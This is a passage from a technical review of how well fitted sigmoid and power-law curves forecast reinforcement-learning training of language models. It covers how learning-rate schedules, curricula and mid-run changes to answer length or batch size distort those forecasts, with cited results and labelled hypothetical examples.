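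The comparison of answer lengths was a better test because there was more left to predict. When Khatri and colleagues trained further, the version with longer answers overtook the standard one, as its fitted curve had forecast. They fitted the curves for such runs at half the target length, and the targets in their larger experiments ranged from 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. If this run had a target of 30,000, the fitted data ended when the model had made about 63% of its gain, and the forecast covered the rise to about 86%. With a starting score of 0.35, the score would rise by nearly 0.07 over that stretch, five times the rise left to predict in the 100,000 GPU-hour test. A longer target would have made the forecast easier.

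Another case is a run trained on mathematics and code together, which produced a separate curve for each, with an exponent of 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. By these parameters, the model makes 90% of its mathematics gain by about 8,500 GPU-hours and 90% of its code gain by about 12,600. The extended scores followed both curves. Code is the harder test because its scores approach their ceiling more slowly, leaving more of the gain to forecast at any given stopping point.

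Khatri and colleagues also fitted curves to other developers' published recipes. They extended each run to check the forecast, and report that the two agreed closely for stable recipes, naming their own and one from the company MiniMax. Their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

### The sigmoid against a straight line

Cheng and colleagues tested the sigmoid and the log-linear law on their two Qwen runs, one trained on mathematics alone and the other on mathematics with some coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350. Because answers became longer during training, the full 350 steps used nearly twice the GPU-hours of the first 200.

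The mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, but the run with added code began to level off. For that run, the sigmoid followed later scores better on MATH500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems), the AIME mathematics competitions, the planning test ACPBench and the average over benchmarks, while the straight line increasingly overestimated scores as training continued. In both runs, forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for coding and planning, and the average was steadier than any single benchmark.

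Cheng and colleagues published the coefficients needed to calculate each formula's forecast for step 350. The table uses their fits against training steps, which led to the same conclusions as their fits against GPU-hours.

| Benchmark | Mathematics run: sigmoid | Mathematics run: line | Run with code: sigmoid | Run with code: line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 90.2% | 89.4% | 89.9% | 91.8% |
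| AIME 2024 | 36.0% | 38.2% | 45.5% | 54.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 25.8% | 28.7% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 36.8% | 35.6% | 37.4% | 38.5% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 70.9% | 69.1% | 73.7% | 78.6% |

For the mathematics run, the two formulas forecast almost the same average over these five benchmarks, 51.9% for the sigmoid and 52.2% for the line, so a closer match to the line is weak evidence that the run had no ceiling. The forecasts differ most on AIME 2025, by 2.9 points. With 32 answers to each of that competition's 30 problems, the random sampling of answers alone produces a standard error of up to 1.6 points.

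In the run with code, the averages are 56.1% and 59.9%, and the formulas differ by more than nine points on AIME 2024, so the sigmoid's success here is stronger evidence. Such scores are still noisy, however. At step 200 the model had already reached 46.2% on AIME 2024, slightly above both the 45.5% that the curve gives for step 350 and the fitted asymptote of 45.8%.

The two runs may have favoured different formulas because their fitting windows ended at different points relative to the midpoint of the curve. In the run with added code, the window ended at 2.7 to 4.2 times the midpoint on every benchmark, late enough for the curve to have begun to bend. In the mathematics run, it ended at 1.5 times the midpoint or earlier on three of the five benchmarks. Those data contained little information about a ceiling, so the sigmoid had no advantage over a straight line, and its extra parameter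 could fit noise.

Cheng and colleagues point out that their test is more demanding than those of Khatri and colleagues and of Tan and colleagues, who score their models on held-out problems from the training distribution. Benchmark scores can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with progress on the training problems. But the test covers only two runs, both from the same base model, and repeating either might favour the other formula on the benchmarks where the forecasts are close.

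### Power laws in short runs

Tan and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the work on sigmoids. They find that a power law fits reinforcement learning well and predicts the later part of a run from the earlier part. Their equation is

log L = −k × log C + E

where L is the test loss, C is compute in FLOPs, and k and E are constants for a given model. They fitted it to Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes and to four Llama 3 models, and report an R² above 0.99 for every family of fits.

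Since L is one minus the pass rate, the equation can be written as R = 1 − D / C^k, where D is a constant. This is the power law that Khatri and colleagues rejected, with the ceiling fixed at 1.0 for every model.

The two groups studied different stages of training. A run in Tan and colleagues' main experiments lasts about 100 steps and passes once through roughly 53,000 problems, in order of increasing difficulty. Khatri and colleagues usually discard about that much of each run, the first pass through a dataset of similar size. The comparison is rough, since the models and batch sizes differ. But it shows how a power law without a useful ceiling can forecast well within one study and badly in another, because the ceiling hardly affects the forecast over a short run that is still improving.

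An appendix to Tan and colleagues' paper fits an S-shaped curve as well. Its formula for a model of a given size is

L = L_floor + λ / (1 + (D / D_0)^β)

Here D is the number of problems the model has trained on, L_floor is the loss that remains after unlimited training, λ is the most that training can reduce the loss, D_0 is the midpoint, and β sets the steepness. The curve is the sigmoid from earlier sections turned upside down, with data in place of compute. Part of L_floor is the same for all models, and part shrinks as the number of parameters grows.

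The researchers fitted this curve to the first 30% of training for five models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and it closely matched the rest. This is the longest forecast within a run in any of these studies, covering 3.4 times as many problems as the fitting window. However, the window ended well past the curve's midpoint, D_0. The fitted values of D_0 lie between about 3,600 and 5,900 problems, and the window included 15,360, or 2.6 to 4.3 times as many. These ratios are in much the same range as those in the successful sigmoid forecasts of Khatri and colleagues.

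An S-curve and a power law both predict the later part of these runs from the earlier part, although only the S-curve has a ceiling below 100%. The researchers present the S-curve as an alternative for future work because several of its parameters are still poorly determined. They also show that its steepest section looks like a power law on log-log axes. Continuing the runs for several more passes would have distinguished the two curves.

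Repeating the data can also end the improvement altogether. Tan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on smaller sets of problems, repeating them to keep the total amount of training the same. Up to 25 repetitions made no significant difference to the final loss. With 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit and did worse on new problems. Every formula in this section rises forever or levels off, so none can represent a falling score. Long runs usually involve many passes through the same problems, so a developer who extends a forecast a long way also assumes that the run will end before overfitting begins.

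### Predicting one run from others

A forecast can use other runs in place of the early part of the same run. Tan and colleagues fitted their power law to models with up to 32 billion parameters and used the results to predict how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. They assume that the slope k grows with the number of parameters N but approaches a limit:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0 / N)

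where K_max is the limit and N_0 is the model size at which k reaches half of it. For the base models, meaning those without instruction tuning, the smaller models gave K_max = 0.152 and N_0 = 17.4 billion. These values put the slope for 72 billion parameters at 0.122. The fits that use early measurements from each model, including the largest, put it at 0.114, so the forecast was about 7% too high. For the instruction-tuned models, the two estimates agree at 0.103.

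If the researchers had assumed that the largest base model would learn at the same rate as the 32-billion-parameter model, they would have predicted a slope of about 0.098, which is 14% too low. The formula for k therefore improves the forecast, though the differences are small in practice. Ten times as much compute reduces the share of wrong answers by about 25% with the predicted slope of 0.122, and by about 23% with the measured slope of 0.114.

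The formula predicts only the slope of the curve, not E, which sets its level, so the smaller models alone are not enough to predict the larger model's score. The S-curve has the same limitation. To apply it to the 72-billion-parameter model, the researchers kept the general shape from the smaller models but estimated λ and D_0 for the 72-billion-parameter model itself.

The chess study *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* predicts both the level and the slope from pre-training. The researchers trained small language models on records of human games, then on examples of reasoning about chess positions, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. They examined 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, with runs of 1,000 to 5,000 steps for models of 20 to 680 million parameters.

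Most of these runs ended before the score flattened, so the researchers fitted each run's score with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. The line gives the run's score at a chosen amount of compute and its gain for every tenfold increase in compute. Models with a lower prediction error after pre-training scored higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.93 at the low end of the compute range and 0.99 at the high end. The gain per tenfold increase was larger for models with more pre-training data, with a correlation of 0.84.

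To test the relationship, the researchers left out one run at a time, fitted the formulas to the others, and predicted the missing run from its model's size, pre-training data and prediction error. They report that the predictions match the missing runs well. This kind of forecast can guide a developer before reinforcement learning begins on a model, but it requires a large collection of finished runs with the same recipe. Each missing run also lay within or near the range of the others, which makes it easier to predict than a run with a larger model. The paper also uses its formulas to compare hypothetical models with up to 2 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest model the researchers pre-trained, but it has no runs to check those calculations against.

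The straight line began to fail where scores approached saturation. On the easier puzzles, the stronger models had little room to improve, so their fitted slopes were lower and they looked like slow learners. The researchers therefore restricted this analysis to puzzles of intermediate difficulty and described the relationship as local. They found a similar pattern in mathematics, using 14 pre-training checkpoints of a single 1-billion-parameter model.

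Meta's announcement of log-linear gains for Muse Spark, like these results, describes growth. A straight line through a run's scores shows that the formula can describe them, but it tests forecasting only if someone draws it before seeing the later scores.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of formula. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* found that, for its agents in the games Starpilot and Craftax, Elo, a rating of relative strength first used in chess, was more predictable than return, the total reward an agent collects in a game. Those agents are not language models, so the result is little evidence about which formula suits reasoning tasks. But it suggests that a developer whose fit fails should consider the score as well as the curve. The pass rate, for example, cannot exceed 100%, and its progress depends on the mix of easy and hard problems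 in the test set.

### How far the tests reach

The forecasts by Khatri and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues mostly reach about twice the compute used for fitting, and 2.8 times for Scout. The S-curve of Tan and colleagues reaches 3.4 times the training data used for fitting. In pre-training, by contrast, developers use small runs to plan runs many times larger. Nobody has yet shown that the first few percent of a reinforcement learning run can predict its end with similar accuracy, and the algebra of the sigmoid suggests that such a forecast would fail for any run that had not yet reached its midpoint.

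Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with a stored solution. One run by Khatri and colleagues and one by Cheng and colleagues included code. Scores on outside tests sometimes diverged from the held-out curve. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with smaller batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks early, while their held-out pass rate kept rising. Tan and colleagues trained only on mathematics and found that coding and science scores changed little, while some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. An accurate forecast of the held-out curve would not have predicted either problem.

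In each test on held-out problems, training rewarded the model for answers that a checker accepted, and the forecast was for the share of answers that the same kind of checker would accept later. The tests include no independent measure of whether the accepted answers accomplished the intended task.

Khatri and colleagues also selected recipes for stability before the most important tests began. They tried many choices in short runs, extended those that remained stable, and built their final recipe from the best of them. They also kept the learning rate constant after a brief warm-up. The long runs therefore measure the accuracy of the fit only for recipes already known to be stable. A developer who tries a new loss function or a new set of problems faces the additional risk that the run may stop following the fitted curve, and a margin of 0.02 on the asymptote does not account for that risk.

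## Learning-rate schedules

Extending a fitted curve assumes that the later part of a run trains the model in the same way as the earlier part. Many developers break this assumption by lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, as the run proceeds. The score then flattens partly because the updates are smaller. A sigmoid has no parameter to distinguish this effect from a recipe approaching its ceiling.

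### Constant, linear and cosine schedules

A schedule gives the learning rate at each step. It usually begins with a warm-up, during which the rate climbs from near zero to a peak η_0. After that, a constant schedule stays at the peak. The two common decaying schedules are

linear: η(t) = η_0 × (1 − t / T)

cosine: η(t) = η_0 × (1 + cos(πt / T)) / 2

where t counts steps since the warm-up and T is the planned number of steps. The cosine stays near the peak at first, falls fastest in the middle and approaches zero gently. Some versions level off at a floor instead of reaching zero.

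The sum of the learning rates over all steps so far roughly measures how much training has taken place, because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each update so that the learning rate largely determines its size. For a cosine schedule, the share of the total sum reached after a fraction s of the run is s + sin(πs) / π. Halfway through the run, this is 0.5 + 0.318, or about 82%.

| Share of the run completed | Summed rate used, constant | Summed rate used, linear | Summed rate used, cosine |
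|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 44% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.8% |

This is why stopping a run early differs from planning a short one. If a cosine run planned for 10,000 steps is stopped at 5,000, its learning rate is half the peak, and its learning rates so far sum to the equivalent of about 4,090 steps at the peak rate. A run planned for 5,000 steps ends with a rate of zero and a sum equivalent to only 2,500 steps at the peak rate. The stopped run has moved further, but it has missed the small updates at the end, when the noise of individual updates tends to average out. Its score could therefore be higher or lower than the short run's, although both used the same compute.

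With a constant learning rate, the first 5,000 steps of a long run are the same as a complete 5,000-step run, apart from chance, so every point on the curve is also the result of a shorter run. A constant rate also makes a run easy to continue. If the rate has decayed to zero, the developer has to raise it again before the model can learn more, which changes the recipe.

### How a decaying schedule produces a false ceiling

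In a hypothetical recipe, progress depends only on the summed learning rate. At a constant peak rate, it follows a sigmoid with R_0 = 0.30, A = 0.80, B = 1.7 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. The developer instead uses a cosine schedule that falls from the same peak to zero at 20,000 GPU-hours, with every step taking the same time. The summed learning rate over the whole run equals that of 10,000 GPU-hours at the peak rate, which is the midpoint, so the run achieves exactly half of the possible gain.

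| Compute (GPU-hours) | Score, constant rate | Score, cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.418 | 0.410 |
| 10,000 | 0.550 | 0.508 |
| 15,000 | 0.633 | 0.545 |
| 20,000 | 0.682 | 0.550 |

A sigmoid fitted through the cosine schedule's scores at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours has an asymptote of 0.56. The fit looks excellent because it stays within about 0.006 of the true scores between those points. It also passes the midpoint check, since the measurements extend to 3.5 times the fitted midpoint of about 5,700 GPU-hours. The developer would conclude that the recipe has little room left to improve, but in this example its score would have risen towards 0.80 with a constant learning rate.

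Fitting only the first half of the run causes a different error. A sigmoid through the scores at 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours forecasts a final score of 0.58, but the actual final score is 0.55. The forecast is too high because the fit excludes the slowest part of the schedule. The sigmoid's asymptote of 0.63 is still far too low.

The long runs of Khatri and colleagues avoid this problem. Their learning rate rises linearly over the first 100 steps and then stays at 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a falling learning rate can't explain why the curves flatten. In most of the runs, the fitting window starts after about 1,000 steps, well after the warm-up. In the 100,000 GPU-hour run, which used larger batches, the warm-up ended at roughly 1,350 GPU-hours, just before the window started.

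The fitted asymptotes come from runs with a constant learning rate. In pre-training, lowering the rate at the end of a run usually improves the model. If the same holds in reinforcement learning, decaying the rate at the end could raise the score above the fitted asymptote.

### Whether progress follows the summed rate

The example assumes that one step at the peak learning rate has the same effect as two steps at half that rate. The best available check comes from experiments with a different purpose. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with several variants at equal compute, using 1,668 training runs on six small models. Most of the runs use a constant rate of 10⁻⁶. In a few experiments, with 24 random seeds per setting, the researchers either held the rate constant at twice that value or started there and lowered it linearly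 to zero by the end of the budget.

The decaying schedule has the same average rate as the standard one, so the two sums are nearly equal. They differ slightly because the rate falls with the number of generated tokens and answers change in length. The table gives the change in final accuracy for ordinary GRPO relative to the standard constant rate, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Schedule | Summed rate relative to standard | Change in points |
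|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Constant, doubled | about 2 | +2.7 (1.4 to 4.0) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Constant, doubled | about 2 | −3.2 (−3.9 to −2.4) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Linear, from doubled rate to zero | about 1 | +0.4 (−0.5 to 1.2) |

The decaying run rises faster at first, when its rate is higher, and finishes level with the standard run, as the summed rate would suggest. The result for Qwen3-0.6B only partly agrees. Doubling a run's length also doubles the sum, but in a separate set of 12 seeds it raised accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 2.7 for doubling the rate.

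Doubling the constant learning rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B doubled the sum of learning rates but produced a worse model, which contradicts the simplification. The sum can help compare schedules only while the rate is low enough for the model to keep improving. It probably also understates the effect of the last steps of a decaying run. The final quarter of a cosine schedule contributes only 2.5% of the sum, but if small updates average out earlier noise, the score could rise by much more than that share implies. In the hypothetical run, the final score would then be above 0.55.

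A learning rate that is too high can also look good over a few updates. In an earlier experiment by Singh and colleagues, 32 updates at 10⁻⁵ raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 5.6 points. Over the main budget, which allows ordinary GRPO almost 600 updates, the same rate made every variant worse. The two experiments used different training code, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a fit to the early gains would not predict the later decline, so a developer who relied on such fits would tend to choose too high a rate.

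### Comparing recipes under different schedules

The schedule can also affect which of two recipes looks better. Before each step, one variant in the same study, the critic filter, predicts how likely the model is to solve each of 24 candidate problems. It then trains on the six with a predicted chance of success closest to 50%, plus two others chosen at random.

With the standard constant rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the filter's lead over ordinary GRPO peaked at 2.6 points after three-sixteenths of the budget and fell to 0.8 by the end. Doubling the constant rate lowered the final accuracy of both methods and left the filter 1.1 points ahead. Under the decaying schedule, the lead fell to 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9.

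A developer using a constant rate would therefore have adopted the filter, while one using the decaying schedule would have found no reliable difference at the end. The interval still includes 0.8, so the experiment doesn't establish that the decay removed the gain. But the pattern makes sense if the filter mainly speeds up early training, because a higher initial rate does the same. Ordinary GRPO with the decaying schedule finished within half a point of the filter at the constant rate, a difference that chance could explain.

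A smaller midpoint or a larger exponent in a fitted curve may therefore reflect how well the learning rate suits each recipe. Before crediting a new component with faster learning, a developer should tune the learning rate of the recipe without it. The results are weaker evidence about the asymptote, because the researchers compared accuracies at fixed budgets. Their closest test of the asymptote was to train both methods on Qwen3-0.6B for twice the budget at a constant rate. The filter's lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.5, which is more consistent with a difference in speed than in the asymptote.

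### When a constant rate fails

Developers can't use constant learning rates for every forecast, because Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, describe a setting where constant rates don't work. They trained 8-billion-parameter base models on mathematics problems with GRPO. Their main setup uses 64 answers per step, a twelfth of Khatri and colleagues' standard batch.

In this setup, constant learning rates caused the model to collapse, whether the researchers trained all of its parameters or only small added matrices. A cosine schedule with a warm-up over the first tenth of the run and a minimum of 15% of the peak rate prevented the collapse, so they used it in all their experiments. They contrast the collapse with a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which found constant rates stable with large batches.

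The comparison changes the warm-up and the decay together, so it can't show which of them helped. A third of the way through such a run, the rate is still above 80% of its peak. If the collapse comes early, as the paper's word "immediate" suggests, the warm-up may have mattered more than the decay. That would help forecasting, since a warm-up followed by a constant rate distorts the curve very little. The floor also makes this schedule less misleading than a full cosine decay. Halfway through the run, it has used about 70% of its summed rate, compared with 82% for a full cosine decay.

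Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, found a similar dependence on the learning rate outside mathematics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate simple web pages by clicking, typing and selecting. Before reinforcement learning, a supervised version of the model succeeded in 49.1% of 55 test episodes. Reinforcement learning at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave 52.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Success fell to 33.3% at 10⁻⁵ and to zero at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

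Adding a warm-up and cosine decay stopped the collapse. At moderate rates, the success rate dipped and then recovered, but it never credibly exceeded the starting level. A sigmoid cannot represent such a run, and someone who saw only the data up to the dip could conclude that training had failed. The training code worked, because the same recipe raised success by up to 22 points on other tasks, where the model already succeeded more often with random sampling than when it always chose its most probable next token. The result therefore applies most directly to models with little left to gain, for which choosing the right learning rate mainly avoids harm.

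In these settings a developer faces a trade-off. A constant rate gives a curve that is easier to extrapolate, but the run may not survive long enough for the forecast to matter. A decaying schedule may keep the run stable while bending the curve. (Runs can also collapse because the model stops exploring, which is a separate problem.)

### The precedent in pre-training

Pre-training researchers encountered the mismatch between schedules and run lengths several years earlier. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues argued in 2022 that this advice came partly from using the same schedule length for every run. A score taken partway through a long decay makes a short run look worse than it would with its own schedule. They matched each schedule to the length of its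 run and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Porian and colleagues later reproduced both results and attributed the difference mainly to how Kaplan and colleagues counted the compute of the final layer, warm-ups that were too long for small models, and optimiser settings that did not suit every model size. After correcting these, they obtained the 2022 result without carefully matching the decay to each run. Warm-up is part of the schedule, so schedules did distort the early laws, but the mismatched decay mattered less than Hoffmann and colleagues had supposed.

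### Remedies

One remedy is to train at a constant learning rate, save copies of the model at several points, and briefly continue training each copy while lowering its learning rate to zero. The main run provides a curve free of schedule effects, and the copies' final scores show how well a finished model would score at each compute budget.

Branching also takes fairly little extra compute. If branches leave the trunk at 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours, and each adds a tenth of the compute used up to that point, the total is 19,000 GPU-hours. Four separate runs of the same lengths would take 33,000. But four endpoints are very few for estimating three parameters, so the developer would still need the trunk to establish the shape of the curve.

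Pre-training developers already use this method. In reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues have tested only the constant-rate trunk, for up to 7,400 steps, and Singh and colleagues have trained smaller models at a constant rate to twice their usual budget. Neither group started decay branches from these runs, so it is unknown whether a short decay would raise the pass rate by a predictable amount. The method also needs a stable trunk. To provide one, Kazakov and Javat would have had to change at least the warm-up, learning rate or batch size in their main setup.

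A developer can instead run a separate, complete schedule for each budget and fit the curve to the final scores. This removes the mismatch, but the developer can no longer forecast a run from its own early scores. Singh and colleagues matched their linear decay to a single budget, so their result gives one point on such a curve.

Kazakov and Javat come closer to testing the remedy, with cosine schedules for runs of 168, 337 and 674 steps. With a small set of trainable matrices, their model reached 20.3%, 64.0% and 78.1% respectively. But the runs used the same training problems with different batch sizes, so they differ in more than length. The 20.3% is also a poor guide to any ceiling, because the shortest run was still improving when its schedule ended. A proper test would hold the batch size fixed, fit a curve to the final results of several short runs, and compare the curve's forecast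 with the result of a longer run.

The least demanding option is to fit the sigmoid to the summed learning rate instead of compute, which requires only the logged rates and no extra training. In the hypothetical cosine run, this would recover the true asymptote of 0.80, but only because the example assumes that the sum determines progress. Even there, the data would end at the midpoint, so noisy measurements would leave the asymptote very uncertain. None of the three 2026 studies tested such a fit, and the doubled-rate runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B show that it is unreliable across different peak rates.

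Comparing the two fits is still useful within a single run. If the asymptote is 0.56 when the score is fitted against compute and 0.80 when it is fitted against the summed learning rate, as in the example, the apparent ceiling depends on an untested assumption about how much the late, small updates contribute. The developer can test this assumption by resuming training at the peak rate from a checkpoint saved before the decay. If the score then climbs well past 0.56, the schedule caused the plateau.

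## Curricula and other changes made during a run

Even if the learning rate stays constant, other changes during a run can make its later part unlike its earlier part. The usual changes are to the training problems, the maximum answer length, and the number of answers in each batch. Khatri and colleagues state their equation for a fixed model and fixed training data, but many recipes change the data during the run.

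### Training reward under a curriculum

A curriculum is a rule for choosing which problems the model sees at each point in a run, usually easier ones first. Because the mix of problems changes, training reward no longer tracks the model's skill. Suppose a model solves 60% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and its batches contain four easy problems for every hard one. Its pass rate in training is then 50%. Later it solves 80% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones, but its batches now contain four hard problems for every easy one, so its pass rate in training falls to 40% even though it has improved on both kinds of problem.

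A fixed validation set repairs this. Every evaluation uses the same problems in the same proportions, so a higher score means that the model has become better at them. But the speed at which that score rises still depends on the order of the training data, because a prompt teaches the model something under GRPO only if its answers include both successes and failures. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, give the chance of this for a prompt with pass rate p and N answers:

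1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

With 16 answers, nearly every prompt with a pass rate of 50% gives a mixed result. The chance of a mixed result is 81% at a pass rate of 90%, 15% at 99%, and 1.6% at 0.1%. A curriculum that keeps pass rates near the middle therefore produces more learning per GPU-hour. If it then moves on to problems that the model almost never solves, the validation curve flattens, which looks the same on a plot as a recipe approaching its ceiling.

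Tan and colleagues ordered their problems by increasing difficulty, so the slopes described earlier combine the effect of more compute with the effect of harder problems. The mixture of data may matter too. Cheng and colleagues compared two runs whose only intended difference was the addition of 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 mathematics problems, and one run kept to a straight line while the other levelled off.

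### A filter with two reported effects

Khatri and colleagues' recipe includes a simple curriculum. The training program records how often the model solves each prompt and permanently removes any prompt whose pass rate reaches 0.9. The reasoning is that a prompt that has become easy usually stays easy, so the model would learn little from the compute used on further attempts.

Khatri and colleagues describe the effect of this filter in two ways. In the abstract, they list curriculum among the details that mainly change efficiency "without materially shifting the asymptote". In the caption of the plot that compares runs with and without the filter, and in the accompanying text, they write that the filter gives a higher asymptote. They kept the sentence from the abstract in the 2026 conference version. In their slides for the talk, they put data curriculum under training efficiency, and only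 the loss function and numerical precision under higher asymptotes.

Both descriptions could be true, because they may refer to different comparisons. The plot comes from the short first-stage runs, most of which ended by 4,000 GPU-hours. The filter removes nothing until the second pass through the training problems, which begins at about 1,500 GPU-hours, so it would have been active for about a pass and a half. Fitting starts at the same point, so the fit would use about 15 evaluations and end at about 1.6 times the midpoint of the standard recipe's curve. Over such a short window, a run that learns faster can easily get a higher fitted asymptote.

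The filter may also help partly by increasing the effective batch size. When easy prompts leave the pool, a larger share of the remaining prompts gives mixed results and contributes to the update. Larger batches raised the asymptote in the longer runs, so the filter could also raise it for a basic recipe with small effective batches. A recipe that already addresses small effective batches in other ways would gain only speed. The word "materially" also allows for a small change, since a rise in A of less than 0.02 would be within the researchers' margin.

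The 16,000 GPU-hour leave-one-out runs do not settle whether the filter affects the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues write that these runs validated every component of the recipe, but the seven variants they name in the caption to the pass-rate curves do not include one without the filter. A developer therefore should not count on that effect.

The filter was active in the long runs that followed their predicted curves, which is encouraging for forecasting. It changes the training data throughout a run, but it follows the same rule during and after the fitting window, so the fitted parameters can reflect its effect. If a developer makes a change by hand after the window closes, the fit includes no data on the effect of that change.

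### Raising the length limit or the batch size

The table shows how much the fitted parameters changed with the recipe's settings in Khatri and colleagues' larger runs. Every run in the table trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Each row changes one setting of the standard recipe, which uses 768 answers per step, 16 answers per prompt and about 14,000 tokens per answer.

| Setting | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
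|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| About 32,000 tokens per answer | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| 512 answers per step | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 2,048 answers per step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| 8 answers per prompt, same total | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.585 |
| 32 answers per prompt, same total | 2,936 | 2.07 | 0.595 |

Longer answers and larger batches each raise the asymptote A by 0.035 and make the midpoint more than four times as late. The number of answers per prompt matters less. The researchers describe the curves as essentially unchanged when it varies, although the asymptotes in the table differ by up to 0.025.

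Many developers would like to raise the token limit partway through a run, to combine the fast start of the short limit with the higher ceiling of the long one. Such a run does not follow a single sigmoid. To show how this affects a forecast, we assume a starting score of 0.35 and a switch from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens after 8,000 GPU-hours. We also assume that the model then continues along the 32,000-token curve from the point where that curve has the same score. This is a guess, since nobody has published the experiment in this form.

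The score at the switch is 0.584. A run with long answers from the start would have needed about 23,000 GPU-hours to reach that score, so the staged run is 15,000 GPU-hours ahead. After the switch, the staged run's score at C total GPU-hours equals the long-answer curve's score at C + 15,000.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Short-answer curve, extended | Limit raised at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.584 | 0.584 |
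| 12,000 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| 16,000 | 0.603 | 0.607 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.635 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.641 |

The old forecast looks accurate for the first 4,000 GPU-hours after the switch, and even at 16,000 its error could plausibly be noise from a single evaluation on 1,000 prompts. The gap becomes obvious only much later, so a developer who checked the forecast shortly after the switch would wrongly conclude that the switch had made no difference.

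Validation needs a fixed length limit as well as fixed problems. If the evaluation limit also rises at the switch, some answers that the old limit would have cut short can finish, and the score may jump without any learning. Evaluating the same checkpoint under both limits would measure this jump.

### Staged recipes and resets

Some published training recipes include deliberate changes during a run. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one such recipe, ProRL, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. They kept training stable with measures that included a penalty for moving away from a reference model, controls on entropy, and policy resets. The trained model rivaled larger ones on some benchmarks. But the compute axis doesn't show the resets. A sigmoid fitted before a reset can predict the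 rest of the run only if the reset leaves the speed of learning and the ceiling unchanged, and a developer who resets a stalled run hopes to change at least one of them.

CoScale-RL, a procedure by Chen and colleagues, changes almost everything during training. It starts from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and sorts problems by pass rate. Problems below 5% count as unsolvable, and the researchers first train the model on several worked solutions to each. Problems between 5% and 70% go into reinforcement learning in separate groups, and a group that makes no progress gets more rollouts per problem. Problems above 70% count as solved. To combine the groups, the researchers collect the last 100 correct answers to each problem and train the initial model to imitate them. In the final round, they repeat the training from the initial model so that it does not forget what it learned in earlier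 rounds.

On held-out combinatorics and probability problems from one collection, accuracy rose from 2.6% to 14.2%. The researchers' own version of Khatri and colleagues' recipe reached 5.8%, although it started from a model trained on one solution per problem rather than several. A plot of the procedure's score against total compute would combine segments from different training processes. A developer could fit a curve within one group and one round, but the forecast would apply only until the end of that round.

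### A plateau in the middle of a run

A curve can mislead in the same way even if the developer changes nothing, because a fixed set of problems may contain groups that the model learns at very different times. In a hypothetical example, half of the problems follow a sigmoid with a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and the other half follow one with a midpoint of 50,000. Both sigmoids have B = 2, a starting score of 0 and a ceiling of 1.

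| Compute (GPU-hours) | Early half | Late half | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.006 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 | 0.94 | 0.025 | 0.48 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 50,000 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.9996 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A sigmoid through the average scores at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours has an asymptote of 0.52. Between those points it stays within 0.002 of the true average, a difference too small for any realistic evaluation to detect. It also passes the midpoint check, because the window ends at 3.8 times the fitted midpoint of about 2,100 GPU-hours. But the forecast for 100,000 GPU-hours is 0.52 and the true score is 0.90, because the fitted plateau is only where the first half's learning ends.

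Doubling the run to 16,000 GPU-hours gives only a weak warning, with a score of 0.54 against a forecast of 0.51. Refitting the curve to the scores at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours gives an asymptote of 0.62, which is still far too low. The change in the parameters is more informative than the forecast error. The exponent falls from 1.9 to 0.9 while the asymptote rises, because it takes a more gradual curve to fit gains that arrive later than a single sigmoid allows. In the 100,000 GPU-hour run of Khatri and colleagues, the parameters moved in the same direction when the fitting window grew, but the changes were small enough to be chance.

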